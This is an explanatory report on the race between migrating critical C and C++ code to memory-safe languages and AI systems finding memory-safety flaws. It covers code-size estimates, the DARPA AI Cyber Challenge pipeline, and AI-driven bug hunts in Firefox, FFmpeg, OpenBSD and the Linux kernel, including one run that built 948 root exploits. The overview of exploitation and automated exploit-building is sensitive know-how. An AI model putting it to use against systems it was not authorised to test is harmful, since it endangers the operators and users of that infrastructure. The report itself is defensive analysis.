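# Can critical software move to memory-safe languages before AI finds the flaws in its C and C++?

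## What is racing against what?

A program written in a memory-safe language can read and write only the memory to which it has a valid claim. C and C++ are memory-unsafe, so the programmer must keep track of where each piece of data begins and ends and when the program has finished with it. Engineers accept that burden because, as Microsoft's *We need a safer systems programming language* (2019) explains, automatic memory management often adds too much run-time overhead for operating-system kernels, networking code and other software that everything else depends on. Much of the software under critical infrastructure is therefore written in C and C++.

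A single mistake in such code can give an attacker control of a machine. AI systems now find these mistakes quickly and cheaply, while the software industry's move to memory-safe languages, notably Rust, is taking years.

### How a program loses control of its memory

The following C function copies a user's name into a space with room for ten characters.

```c
void greet(const char *input, size_t length) {
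    char name[10];
    for (size_t i = 0; i < length; i++)
        name[i] = input[i];
    /* ... use name ... */
}
```

C numbers the ten slots from 0 to 9. If someone sends eleven characters, the last pass of the loop writes to `name[10]`, which does not exist, and the eleventh character overwrites whatever the program keeps next in memory. The compiler accepts the code, and the program does not check for this error, called an out-of-bounds write, when it runs. *The Case for Memory Safe Roadmaps* (2023), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners in four other countries, likens such errors to asking for item 11 from a list of only 10.

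Adding a line before the loop to compare `length` with 10 would fix the function. Real cases are harder to spot. Alexandru Pitis found a flaw in Microsoft's Edge browser where the programmer had written a correct check, but another step could change the string's length between the check and the copy.

A use-after-free happens when a program gives a block of memory back for reuse ("frees" it) but later reads or writes at the old address. By then the block may hold something else, possibly data that an attacker arranged to put there.

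Either mistake can give an attacker control because a program keeps the addresses that determine what runs next in memory alongside its data. One of these, the return address, is typically stored near `name` and is where the processor resumes when the function ends. An attacker who overruns the array with well-chosen bytes can replace that address and so choose what the processor runs next. A freed block can give an attacker similar control if the program later reads a function's address from it. Attackers often start by finding a crash, according to *Software Memory Safety* (2023) by the US National Security Agency (NSA). They feed the program huge numbers of random or crafted inputs, a technique called fuzzing, until one crashes it, and then study the code to learn what a more carefully designed input could do.

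Manufacturers have added defenses against attacks that exploit memory flaws. Processors can block the execution of anything in memory set aside for data, and operating systems randomize the memory layout so that attackers cannot know addresses in advance. Attackers responded by combining fragments of the program's own code and by making programs leak their addresses. The defenses still make attacks harder, and Miller (2020), a Microsoft security engineer, reported that most of the company's vulnerabilities were not known to have been exploited. But *It is time to standardize principles and practices for software memory safety* (Watson, Baldwin and colleagues, 2025) points out that one faulty line among millions can be enough to give an attacker total control.

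### What a memory-safe language does instead

According to the Australian Signals Directorate, memory-safe languages move the bookkeeping from the developer to the compiler or interpreter, the tools that turn source code into a running program. These languages prevent out-of-bounds writes with bounds checks. The program stores each array's length and compares every index with it, unless the compiler can show in advance that the index fits. If the same loop is written in Rust, the program stops with an error at the eleventh character. Stopping can also cause harm, especially in a control system, but the attacker cannot choose what runs next.

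Use-after-free needs a different remedy. Languages such as Java, C#, Go and Python use a garbage collector, a component that reclaims a block of memory only when the program can no longer reach it. The collector uses processor time and memory, and its pauses are hard to predict. This is tolerable in an office application but awkward in a kernel or a small industrial controller.

Rust manages memory without a garbage collector. Under the rules in Rust's *Ownership*, each value has exactly one owner, and the program frees the value when execution leaves the part of the code where the owner exists. Other code may borrow a reference to the value, but the compiler rejects any program in which a reference could outlive what it refers to, or in which one part of the code could change data while another part still holds an ordinary reference to it. These rules are meant to prevent the pattern behind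 a use-after-free that Steven Hunter found in Edge. The browser took the address of a buffer, then ran more of a web page's JavaScript, which could release the buffer, and then used the old address. Microsoft traced the root cause to several pointers leading to the same changeable data, and concluded that C and C++ have no tools to rule this out.

The Rust compiler rejects any program that it cannot confirm is safe, including some correct programs. Code that drives hardware directly or calls a C library also does things that no compiler can verify. For these cases, programmers can use unsafe Rust, which is code in blocks marked `unsafe` where they, rather than the compiler, must guarantee some of the memory rules. The Rust project's handbook lists five operations that such a block permits, including following a raw pointer (a memory address with no compiler guarantees) and calling a function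 that is itself unsafe. Rust's other checks still apply inside the block. When a memory error turns up, reviewers can look in the marked blocks first, but the marking does not prevent the error.

Few programs are written entirely in memory-safe languages. A Rust program often calls C libraries, and Watson and colleagues note that the software that runs Java, JavaScript and Python programs is often written in C and C++. CISA expects most developers to work with both safe and unsafe languages for the foreseeable future.

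### Where the 70% figure comes from

Advocates of migration often say that about 70% of security vulnerabilities are memory-safety flaws, in which a program reads or writes outside a buffer or uses memory after freeing it. The number comes mainly from two sources.

The first is Matt Miller's 2019 talk at BlueHat IL, a security conference, which Microsoft's *A proactive approach to more secure code* (2019) brought to a wider audience. Microsoft counted the vulnerabilities it had fixed and given a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. From 2006 to 2018, about 70% were memory-safety problems, and the yearly share barely changed.

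The second is a count by Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Google's *An update on memory safety in Chrome* (2021) dates the count to 2020. The project reviewed 912 security bugs of high or critical severity since 2015, all affecting the Stable version that ordinary users run. Chromium's *Memory safety* reports that around 70% of them, or roughly 640 bugs, were mistakes with C or C++ pointers, and that half of those were use-after-free bugs.

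Each figure is a share of the flaws found and fixed in one organisation's own software. Neither figure measures the share of attacks that use memory-safety flaws, the number of flaws still unfound, or the vulnerability density (vulnerabilities per million lines of code). Microsoft counted every vulnerability with a CVE, while Chromium counted only serious ones. Later accounts tend to apply the figure more broadly. *The Great Refactor* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, applies the 70% to all security vulnerabilities in C and C++ code, which neither Microsoft nor Chromium measured.

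Other counts suggest that the two companies are not unusual. Watson and colleagues attribute around two thirds of critical vulnerabilities in every major body of systems software, including Linux, Android and iOS, to memory-safety flaws. CISA cites an analysis by Google's Project Zero team in which such flaws made up 67% of the zero-days of 2021, which are flaws that attackers used before the maker had a fix. The share can fall below 70%, though. CPO Magazine, covering later guidance from the NSA and CISA, gives Microsoft's more recent share as about 50%, and Vander Stoep (2025) reports a share below 20% on Android, where developers have moved much new code to safer languages.

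### One flaw from start to finish

In 2016 Matt Miller accidentally introduced a memory-safety flaw into Windows kernel code that reads executable files. Miller later used it to show how easily an expert can make mistakes in C. A researcher known as j00ru found the flaw, which was catalogued as CVE-2019-1345. Its vulnerability lifetime, the time between a flaw entering the code and being fixed, was therefore about three years.

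The events of those years need separate names. Miller introduced the flaw. At some point it became discoverable, meaning that an attacker with realistic skill, tools and money could have found it. Nobody can date that moment exactly, because it depends on the searchers as much as on the code. Then j00ru found the flaw. Such a finding starts as a candidate finding, a suspicion that a person or a reproducing test has yet to confirm. Microsoft then received a report. Its Security Response Center assesses each report, developers write a fix, and the company releases it on its regular "Update Tuesday".

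At that stage the flaw is patched upstream, which means the source code has been corrected but the machines in use are still vulnerable. A machine has a deployed fix only when it runs the corrected version. With Windows, one company controls every step before installation. A fix to an open-source library has to pass through more organizations. After the library's maintainers correct it, the distributors of operating systems and the makers of products that contain the library must each adopt the new version before an operator can install it.

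```
introduced -> discoverable -> found -> reported -> patched upstream -> deployed
              |<---------------------- exposure window ---------------------->|
```

The exposure window opens when attackers can feasibly find a flaw and closes when someone has fixed or replaced the flawed code on running systems. It closes at different times on different machines. Watson and colleagues observe that known vulnerabilities sometimes persist for years in unpatched systems, and some systems cannot be patched at all. IFP adds that operators of critical infrastructure often keep outdated software because they fear breaking a working system. A published patch can even increase the risk to these operators, since attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw.

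Better search tools make the exposure window open earlier. Suppose a flaw has sat in a widely used library since 2005, too obscure for anyone to find at a reasonable cost. The flaw is already two decades old, but its exposure window has not opened. Once a cheap tool can find it, the window opens on every system that contains the library, including those whose operators have not thought about it in ten years.

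### The three rates

Let *E* be the number of flaws inside their exposure window at a given moment. Attackers could feasibly find these flaws, and running systems still contain them. Then, over a year,

change in *E* = *A* − *D* − *R*

where *A* is the number of flaws that come within attackers' reach, *D* is the number that defenders close by deploying fixes, and *R* is the number that vanish because someone has replaced the unsafe code on running systems. The last of these is itself a product: millions of lines replaced in the year, times the density of findable flaws in those lines, times the fraction of flaws that the replacement removes.

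AI affects all three. It raises *A* by making old flaws findable. It can raise *D*, because defenders can search with the same tools and have AI draft patches, although someone must still test and install each fix. It may also raise *R* by rewriting code.

To keep up with attackers, replacement only has to remove the flaws that defenders don't fix in other ways. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 flaws a year come within attackers' reach and defenders fix 900, so the backlog grows by 100 a year. Replacing code that holds another 50 each year halves that growth, and replacing code that holds 150 shrinks the backlog. If defenders fix only 300, replacing code that holds 150 still leaves the backlog growing by 550 a year.

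### New code and old code

Migration to memory-safe languages can take two forms, which affect different parts of this sum. One is writing new code in a memory-safe language and leaving the old code alone. The other is translation, or rewriting existing C or C++ in a memory-safe language, by hand or with AI, while keeping its behaviour.

Google argued in 2024 for writing new code in memory-safe languages and concluded that there was no need to rewrite all the old code. Its engineers hold that vulnerabilities decay exponentially, so the density in code of age *t* is the density in new code multiplied by e^(−*t*/λ), where λ is the average vulnerability lifetime. With λ at 2.5 years, the value in Google's simulation, new code has e², or about 7.4, times as many vulnerabilities per line as five-year-old code. With the longer lifetimes from an academic study of open-source software, the factor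 is 3.4. If most flaws are in recent code, writing new code safely removes most of the problem, and the old code improves with age. CISA also advises manufacturers to start with new and smaller projects, since rewriting code that already performs well can be a significant challenge.

The argument weakens once better tools do the searching. Old code has fewer known flaws left because people kept finding and fixing them, and the rate of decay reflects how well those people could search. A better tool might find flaws that have survived fifteen years of human review and fuzzing. Safe new code lowers *A* in later years by adding fewer mistakes, but it doesn't remove the flaws already in the old code.

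Translation reduces the stock directly, but it is much harder to do. The new version has to behave like the old one, including any undocumented behaviour that other programs depend on. CISA suggests running the old and new components side by side and retiring the old one only when their outputs consistently agree. IFP wants AI to do most of the work, and proposes a project to secure 100 million lines of open-source code before 2030. Even a perfect translation counts towards *R* only after it has reached the machines that ran the original, which is as slow as rolling out any patch.

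The race is between attackers finding flaws, defenders deploying fixes, and engineers replacing the code in which the flaws occur. Replacing code has always been the slowest of the three. Can it become fast enough to matter while attackers are still getting faster at finding flaws?

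## How much C and C++ does critical infrastructure run?

Nobody has published a full count of the C and C++ code used in power grids, hospitals, banks and telephone networks, only partial counts that use different methods. Anyone can count the lines in an open-source project, but makers of industrial controllers or medical devices usually keep their source code private and ship only the compiled program. Even someone with all the source code would have to trace which other software each program depends on, a task that CISA's *Exploring Memory Safety in Critical Open Source Projects* (2024) describes as possibly intractable.

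### 172 open-source projects

CISA carried out its study with the FBI and the Australian and Canadian cyber security agencies. They began with a list of critical projects that the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, had compiled using activity measures and expert judgment. The agencies found public repositories for 172 projects and counted the lines of code in each language with a program called cloc, leaving out blank lines and comments. They classed C, C++, assembly and the less common languages Cython and D as memory-unsafe.

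Of the 172 projects, 90 (52%) contained some memory-unsafe code. This code made up 173.6 million of the 314.8 million lines, or 55%. A few very large projects contained most of it, and the median project had just 25 unsafe lines.

The 55% is too high because the list includes four versions of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. One is the main version, one is for work on virtual machines, and two are for Yocto, a project that builds Linux for embedded devices. The four versions are nearly identical and together contain 95.8 million of the unsafe lines. Counting only the main version leaves 102.5 million unsafe lines out of 240.1 million, or 43%.

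Some smaller entries also look wrong. The study counts 2.2 million unsafe lines in ua-parser-js, a JavaScript library that identifies a visitor's browser. That is more than it counts in the MariaDB database, and CISA acknowledges that cloc may have misclassified some files. U-Boot, a start-up program for embedded devices that is mostly C, is listed with 17,000 lines and no unsafe ones, perhaps because the agencies picked the wrong repository. Without the extra kernels and ua-parser-js, the list holds about 100 million unsafe lines, of which 69 million are in Linux, two web browsers (Chromium and Firefox) and two compilers (GCC and LLVM).

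These counts cover only the code in each project's own repository. Because a program in a memory-safe language may still load C libraries, the agencies also traced the dependencies of three projects. They listed the dependencies with automated tools, checked the lists by hand, then downloaded the source code and counted its lines with cloc.

- Ansible, a Python tool for configuring servers, has no unsafe code of its own, but its eight dependencies bring in 19,000 lines.
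- Home Assistant, a home-automation program, goes from none to 44,000 lines with 44 dependencies.
- Distribution, which stores and delivers packaged applications, goes from 10,000 to 227,000 lines with 283 dependencies.

Even these totals are too low. The agencies left out operating-system libraries and followed only the dependencies that a project declares. Ansible, for example, depends on a cryptography package that relies on OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, but the agencies did not count OpenSSL's C code. By their own count, OpenSSL has 588,000 unsafe lines, which would raise Ansible's total from 19,000 to about 607,000. The Python interpreter that runs Ansible has another 629,000. So although 48% of the projects contain only memory-safe code, far fewer run without any C.

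### Linux, OpenSSL and FFmpeg

The Linux kernel has grown since the agencies counted it. Linux Pro Magazine's *More than 43 Million Lines of Code in Linux Kernel 7.2* (2026) reports a total of over 43 million lines. The blogger sk's *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines* compares four counting tools on the same version and reaches 43 million only by counting every line of every file, including comments, documentation and hardware descriptions. The C source and header files contain 28.0 million lines of actual code, and the Rust files contain 0.11 million.

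Both sk and CISA counted lines with cloc, so their figures are roughly comparable. The kernel grew from 24.7 million lines of memory-unsafe code in the 2024 study to 28.2 million in June 2026, including assembly. It grew even though its developers were also deleting old code. In one recent release they removed more than 140,000 lines, including drivers for obsolete hardware.

OpenSSL is much smaller. Coverity Scan, a service that checks open-source code for defects, counted 696,693 lines in December 2025 (*openssl/openssl*). That is about a fifth more than CISA's count, though the tools may count different things.

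FFmpeg, which decodes and converts audio and video, is not among the 172 projects. Coverity Scan's *FFmpeg/FFmpeg* lists 1,599,846 lines for it in March 2025, while FFmpeg's own report on its automated tests covers only 614,759. Such reports generally count only lines that produce processor instructions, and only in files compiled for the test. The counting method alone can therefore change a project's measured size by a factor of 2.6.

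### Where Microsoft's 50 million and one billion come from

Commonly cited figures put Windows at about 50 million lines of code and Microsoft as a whole at about a billion lines of C and C++.

The Windows figure goes back at least to Vincent Maraia's book *The Build Master*. *How Many Lines of Code in Windows?* (2005) reproduces a chart from the book showing 4–5 million lines for the first version of Windows NT in 1993, 40 million for Windows XP in 2001 and 50 million for Windows Server 2003. The chart does not separate C and C++ from other languages.

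People later applied the number to newer versions of Windows. When dnyge1024 (2020) asked on Microsoft's support forum how many lines of code Windows 10 had, a volunteer answered about 50 million. Another user objected that the figures online were for versions such as XP and Vista, and that no credible source traced them to Microsoft. More recently, Bitfield Consulting's *Rewriting the world in Rust* refers to 50 million lines of C++ in Windows, although the original number covered code in all languages.

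Windows probably has more than fifty million lines of code. It grew about tenfold between 1993 and 2003, and is unlikely to have stopped growing then. Microsoft (2017) reported that the Windows code base had about 3.5 million files and took up some 300 gigabytes in its version-control system. Fifty million lines would average 14 lines per file, which is suspiciously low even though many of the files must be something other than source code.

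The figure of a billion lines has even less support. In December 2025 Galen Hunt, an engineer at Microsoft, advertised a job with the goal of eliminating all the company's C and C++ by 2030, and four days later described the work as a research project. The blog post *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* says that Microsoft wants to get rid of a billion lines, but Hunt's advertisement and correction, both reprinted in the post, give no total. Other writers gave different figures when discussing the advertisement. Windows Central's *My goal is to eliminate every line of C and C++* (2025) says "millions of lines", and Bitfield Consulting gives the 50 million for Windows.

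Microsoft could still have a billion lines of C and C++. *Rust Is Tier-1 Language at Microsoft*, a guest post from Microsoft published by the Rust Foundation, acknowledges that C++ "still dominates" there after decades of development. Google's main repository held 2 billion lines in all languages in 2017, according to freeCodeCamp's *Here’s a diagram of the biggest codebases in history*. A company of similar size could plausibly have half that much C and C++, but this comparison shows only that a billion isn't absurd.

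### Code inside equipment

Industrial controllers, network switches, infusion pumps and cars run firmware, which is software stored in the device itself. Much of it is proprietary, and CISA's study covers only open-source projects. But some of those projects are common ingredients of firmware:

| Component | What it does | Unsafe lines | Share of its code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | Operating system for small devices | 1,530,000 | 84% |
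| Arm Trusted Firmware | Starts and protects Arm processors | 438,000 | 89% |
| BusyBox | Basic commands for small Linux systems | 192,000 | 88% |
| Mbed TLS | Encryption for small devices | 147,000 | 73% |

These shares are about twice the 43% for the list as a whole. CISA expects memory-unsafe languages to remain in use where memory and processing power are limited, particularly in embedded networking and cryptography.

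The table does not show how much C and C++ any one sector runs in total. Estimating that for medical devices, for example, would require knowing which devices contain which components and how much code each manufacturer has added. A manufacturer building on Zephyr could add a small amount of code or several times as much as Zephyr itself contains. Open-source counts therefore give only a minimum for the control systems, network equipment, medical devices and vehicles that use these components.

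### Which lines can an attacker reach?

Adding up the C and C++ in every product overstates the work of rewriting it, because many products contain the same code. For example, the 10,000 unsafe lines in Distribution's repository belong to a general-purpose module that its developers had copied in. If someone rewrites a library well, every product that uses it can adopt the new version. Each product still needs its own update, so one rewritten library may have to be installed in thousands of products.

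Much of the code also never runs on a given machine. The Linux kernel is large mainly because of its drivers, which let it work with specific hardware. The driver for AMD graphics chips alone has about 6.35 million lines, according to sk. Many drivers load only when the matching hardware is present, so a water utility's server without an AMD graphics chip has that code at most as an unused file on its disk.

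Whether a program handles data from strangers matters more. A web server reads requests from anyone who can connect to it, and an image library reads whatever file someone has sent. An attacker can try malformed input on such code as often as they like. By contrast, a compiler mostly reads source code that its user has chosen.

To see how much this changes the total, take the roughly 100 million unsafe lines on CISA's list and keep only standalone projects whose main job is to handle network traffic, encrypted data or files from outside. Sixteen projects clearly fit:

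| Type of code | Projects | Unsafe lines |
|---|---|---|
| Network servers and clients | Apache httpd, HAProxy, curl, nginx, OpenSSH, OpenVPN, Mosquitto | 1.08 million |
| Cryptography | NSS, OpenSSL, GnuPG, Mbed TLS | 1.88 million |
| Compression and file formats | libarchive, zstd, libpng, libjpeg, zlib | 0.38 million |
| Total | 16 projects | 3.3 million |

The total falls by about 97%. In two years the Linux kernel gained more unsafe lines than all sixteen projects contain.

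This selection leaves out exposed code inside larger projects. The kernel's networking code handles every packet that reaches the machine, and a browser runs code from any page the user visits. Adding all the unsafe code in Chromium and Firefox raises the total from 3.3 million to 32 million lines. But the sixteen projects also include some code that no outsider can reach, since the agencies did not exclude test programs.

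Exposure can also vary within a single component. FFmpeg has a decoder and an encoder for Cinepak, an old video format. The decoder, which has 254 lines in FFmpeg's test report, reads video files that may come from an attacker. The encoder, which has 606 lines, only writes Cinepak files, using pictures the program has already decoded. An engineer protecting people from malicious Cinepak files would start with the decoder, which is less than a third of the code.

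Attackers may be able to reach code that is rarely used. FFmpeg's tests run 58.7% of the lines in the coverage report, but none of the 784 lines in its decoder for AGM, an obscure video format. Few people will ever open an AGM file on purpose. But if a program lets FFmpeg detect each file's format, an attacker can choose the format, and an obscure one is attractive because few people have checked its decoder.

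Flaws in code that never handles outside data can still matter once an attacker has got in by another route. A flaw in a driver, for instance, may let someone with an ordinary user account take full control of the machine. Counting only exposed code therefore shows where to begin a migration but leaves out other code that attackers could exploit.

### Low, middle and high estimates

How much code needs to move depends on what the migration is meant to protect. The estimates below use the counts above where they exist and guesses elsewhere.

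| Estimate | What it includes | Calculation (millions of lines) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Standalone open-source code that handles untrusted data | (3.3 for the sixteen projects + 1.6 for FFmpeg) × 2 | 10 million |
| Middle | Major open-source projects, each counted once, plus Windows | 100 for CISA's list + 3.5 for Linux's growth + 1.6 for FFmpeg − 15.6 for compilers + 50 for Windows | 140 million |
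| High | The same open-source projects, plus the private code of Microsoft and equipment makers | 90 for open source + 1,000 for Microsoft + 1,000 for equipment makers | 2 billion |

The low estimate assumes that defenders can leave kernels, browsers and proprietary software in C and C++ and protect them in other ways. The doubling is a guess to cover exposed libraries missing from the list. There are probably many, because the Open Source Security Foundation's ranking favours very active projects, and IFP points to a "long tail" of small libraries that a few volunteers maintain.

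The middle estimate leaves out GCC and LLVM because compilers mostly run on developers' machines, but it includes the browsers because operators use them at work. About 90 million of its lines come from counts of open-source code. The 50 million for Windows is the 2003 figure, and if Windows is now twice that size, the total rises to 190 million. The estimate counts equipment makers' own code as zero, which is certainly too low.

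The high estimate uses the unsupported figure of a billion lines for Microsoft without adjustment. The other billion assumes 1,000 product lines across control systems, network equipment, medical devices and vehicles, each with a million lines of the maker's own C and C++. The number of product lines and the amount of code in each are both invented, and the true figure could be several times higher or lower.

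IFP's target of 100 million lines before 2030 is ten times the low estimate, about 70% of the middle one and 5% of the high one. IFP suggests starting with parsing libraries, network protocols and system utilities. The sixteen exposed projects average about 208,000 unsafe lines, so it would take around 480 projects of that size to reach 100 million. A shorter list would have to include much larger projects, such as the Linux kernel or a browser.

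The middle estimate is the most useful for judging a migration of shared software, since nearly two thirds of it comes from direct counts. But the amount of code it covers is still growing. At its recent pace, the Linux kernel adds about 1.7 million lines of memory-unsafe code a year, so the amount of C in it would keep growing even if engineers translated a million lines into Rust every year.

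## How fast and how cheaply does AI find vulnerabilities?

AI systems can now find serious flaws in heavily tested C and C++ code within hours. Cost estimates from published searches range from a few hundred to a few thousand dollars per flaw, depending on what the searchers counted as a finding and which costs they left out. The best-documented case is the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition that DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025 with its health counterpart, ARPA-H.

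Forty-two teams competed, and seven reached the final in August 2025. The organizers planted flaws in real open-source projects written in C or Java, including the curl download tool and the Wireshark network analyser. The finalists' systems had about 143 hours to find and fix the flaws without human help. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models.

### From source code to patch

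Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, examined the code and competition records of all seven finalists. The systems differ in design, but most follow roughly the same steps:

1. The system chooses which code to examine. Some challenges covered a whole project and others only a recent change, in which case most systems concentrated on the changed lines and the code around them.
2. It forms a hypothesis about where a flaw might be. A language model reads the code, often with help from static analysis tools, which look for suspicious patterns without running the program. The system then ranks the suspects and drops the weak ones.
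3. It tries to trigger the flaw. A fuzzer works through a harness, a small program that passes each input to the code under test. The language model also writes Python scripts that generate inputs aimed at a particular suspect. If a check in the code keeps the fuzzer out, the model can read the check and write an input that passes it. The fuzzer can also start from the model's failed attempts and vary them.
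4. It confirms the crash. A sanitizer, which adds extra checks to the compiled program, stops the program when it touches memory it shouldn't. An input that reliably causes this proves that the flaw exists.
5. It removes duplicates and reports the flaw. Many inputs can trigger the same flaw, so the system compares where the crashes happened. Some systems compared too coarsely, and treated five separate overflows in one function as a single flaw.
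6. It proposes a patch. A model works out the cause, writes a fix and rebuilds the program, then runs the crashing input and usually the project's own tests again. If something fails, the model tries again using the error messages.

Memory-safety flaws suit this process because the sanitizer detects them clearly, whereas a wrong permission check may not crash anything. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, once sent 112 bugs to the developers of Firefox, who confirmed that every one was real.

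Ordinary fuzzing could have found many of the planted flaws. When Zhang and colleagues ran a standard fuzzer for up to six hours on the harnesses that could reach them, it found 30 of the 40 flaws in C and 4 of the 23 in Java. The finalists found 8 of the 10 C flaws and 14 of the 19 Java flaws that the fuzzer missed. Many of these needed input in a complicated format, such as a PDF with an embedded form, which a model can learn from the code but a fuzzer's random changes rarely produce.

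Newer models can find vulnerabilities with a simpler setup. Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code in an isolated container and gave Claude a one-paragraph instruction to find a vulnerability. The model first rated each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting bug. Separate copies then examined different files, starting with the highest-rated, and ran the program to test suspected bugs. A final copy checked whether each reported bug was real and important.

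### How many flaws did the finalists find?

In *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, Andrew Carney, who managed the competition, says that the teams found 54 of 70 planted flaws and patched 43. A later correction to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reduces the number of planted flaws to 63, which raises both rates. The old total still circulates, partly because DARPA's September 2025 podcast episode, *AIxCC*, repeats it.

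| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, as announced | Final, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 70 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (77%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (61%) | 43 (68%) |
| Patched, as a share of those found | 68% | 80% | 80% |

The teams patched 68% of all the planted flaws and 80% of those they identified. DARPA's announcement incorrectly gives 68% as the share of identified flaws that the teams patched.

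The systems improved most at finding flaws, although the two rounds differed in difficulty. The semifinal used only five projects, but the systems had to run in a tightly restricted environment. The 54 flaws are the combined total for seven systems, and the winner, Team Atlanta, proved 43, the most of any team.

DARPA's figure of 54 million lines analysed probably includes the same code several times. Zhang and colleagues list 24 projects, which together contain about 9.6 million lines. Wireshark accounts for 4.9 million of those, and it appeared in seven challenges.

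The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, six in C and 12 in Java. The projects' maintainers had independently found one of the C flaws. The teams patched 11 of the Java flaws and none of the C flaws. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws, of which 10 were in C and 12 were patched.

On average, the systems took 45 minutes to submit a patch, down from two hours in the semifinal. That doesn't include the time a maintainer would need to review it, and a patch can pass every automatic check and still be wrong. When Zhang and colleagues tested Claude Code, Anthropic's general programming tool, human reviewers rejected 20 of the 53 patches that had passed the automatic checks. Some of the rejected patches hid the crash without fixing its cause, and others changed what the program did. Among the finalists, the share of patch submissions that the organizers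 accepted as accurate ranged from 23% to 100%.

### What does the $152 measure?

DARPA gave the average cost as about $152 per "competition task", which is easy to mistake for the price of finding and fixing a flaw. Carney's slides define it as the cost per success, where a success could be any of four things:

- an input that proves a vulnerability
- a patch
- a correct verdict on a bug report supplied by the organizers
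- a bundle linking several of these

A system that proved, patched and bundled a single flaw therefore had three successes.

The seven teams spent $359,000, of which $82,000 went to language models and the rest to cloud computing. At $152 per success, that would cover about 2,360 successes. But the accuracy figures from Zhang and colleagues imply only about 430 correct submissions without duplicates, or about $830 each, so the $152 figure probably counts duplicates. One team's system produced more than 1,200 inputs for a single flaw before it ran out of resources and crashed.

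Dividing the spending by the number of distinct flaws gives a more useful price:

$359,000 ÷ (54 planted + 18 real) ≈ $5,000 per flaw

This is more than a single team would have paid, because seven teams searched the same code and often found the same flaws. Theori, which came third, spent $31,800 and proved 34 flaws, or about $940 each. Team Atlanta spent $103,300 and proved 43, or about $2,400 each. Both prices include patching but leave out two years of engineers' work. The organizers had also supplied the harnesses and made sure there were flaws to find.

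DARPA then offered the finalists another $1.4 million for finding and fixing flaws in important real software. By March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive, they had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Linux, Android and the SQLite database, and DARPA had awarded $830,000. That is $10,000 in prize money per flaw, but the searches may have cost much more or less.

### How much better have the models become?

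The competition used models from early 2025. That year, a researcher named Heelan used OpenAI's o3 model to find a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel's file-sharing server, which attackers could reach over a network. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* explains that Heelan needed no tools beyond the model.

*CyberGym* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for comparing AI models. It contains 1,507 known vulnerabilities from 188 software projects. For each one, the AI receives the vulnerable code and a short description of the flaw, and must produce an input that triggers it. The best systems initially succeeded on about 20%. In Anthropic's own tests on the benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 51%, Opus 4.6 67% and Claude Mythos Preview 83%.

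The 20% and 83% scores are not directly comparable. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) notes that the best early score, 22% for OpenAI's GPT-5, came from a subset of 300 tasks, while Anthropic ran all 1,507. The benchmark also includes a rough description of what to look for, which makes the task easier than searching a project without knowing whether it contains a flaw. And since the flaws are already public, some may have been in a model's training data. Carlini and colleagues give this as a main reason for testing on undiscovered flaws.

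*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for flaws in Firefox using Opus 4.6. The model started on the browser's JavaScript engine and reported a use-after-free within twenty minutes. By the time the researchers had checked and submitted that flaw, the model had found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. Over two weeks, the team scanned nearly 6,000 C++ files and sent 112 reports to Mozilla, which makes Firefox. Of these, 22 were vulnerabilities. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high severity, almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025.

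Mozilla then built its own bug-finding system and later ran it with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected partners in April 2026. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that the model found 271 of the bugs fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity. It fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026.

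Outside researchers reported 41 of the 423 bugs, and Mozilla found some others by fuzzing and similar methods. April's total may also be higher than the long-run rate, because it includes a backlog of old bugs, some of them 15 or 20 years old. A high rating doesn't prove that an attacker could use the flaw, since Mozilla assigns ratings partly by the type of crash and generally doesn't build an exploit to check.

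Some of the old flaws were hard for fuzzers to reach. In FFmpeg, Mythos Preview found a mistake in the decoder for H.264, a very common video format. The decoder divides each frame into slices and records which slice owns each block of pixels, using the number 65,535 to mean "no slice". If a frame has 65,536 slices, one of them has that number, and the decoder writes outside its buffer. Ordinary videos have a handful of slices per frame, so a fuzzer that varies ordinary videos is unlikely to reach the error, but a careful reader of the code can see it. The mistake dates from 2003 and became a vulnerability in 2010. Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to exploit.

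### What do recent searches cost?

Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The search cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash machines over the network. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000.

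The largest search with a published price is a single OpenAI run on the Linux kernel, described in *A thousand fewer paths to root*. Agents using one of the company's unreleased models looked for flaws that would let someone with an ordinary user account take full control of the machine.

In *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits*, Markovic (2026) reports that AI agents first narrowed the search to about 7% of the Linux kernel's code. They produced 2,308 candidate findings within 12 hours, and other agents reproduced 1,724 of them in 30 hours. Further agents built working exploits for 948 distinct flaws, and the system wrote a patch for each.

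| Search | Spending | Result | Cost each |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge final, all teams (2025) | $359,000 | 72 distinct flaws | $5,000 |
| The same final, Theori only | $31,800 | 34 proven flaws | $940 |
| OpenBSD (2026) | Under $20,000 | Several dozen findings | Under $560, if there were at least 36 |
| Linux kernel (October 2026) | $1,213,430 | 948 flaws, each with an exploit and a patch | $1,280 |

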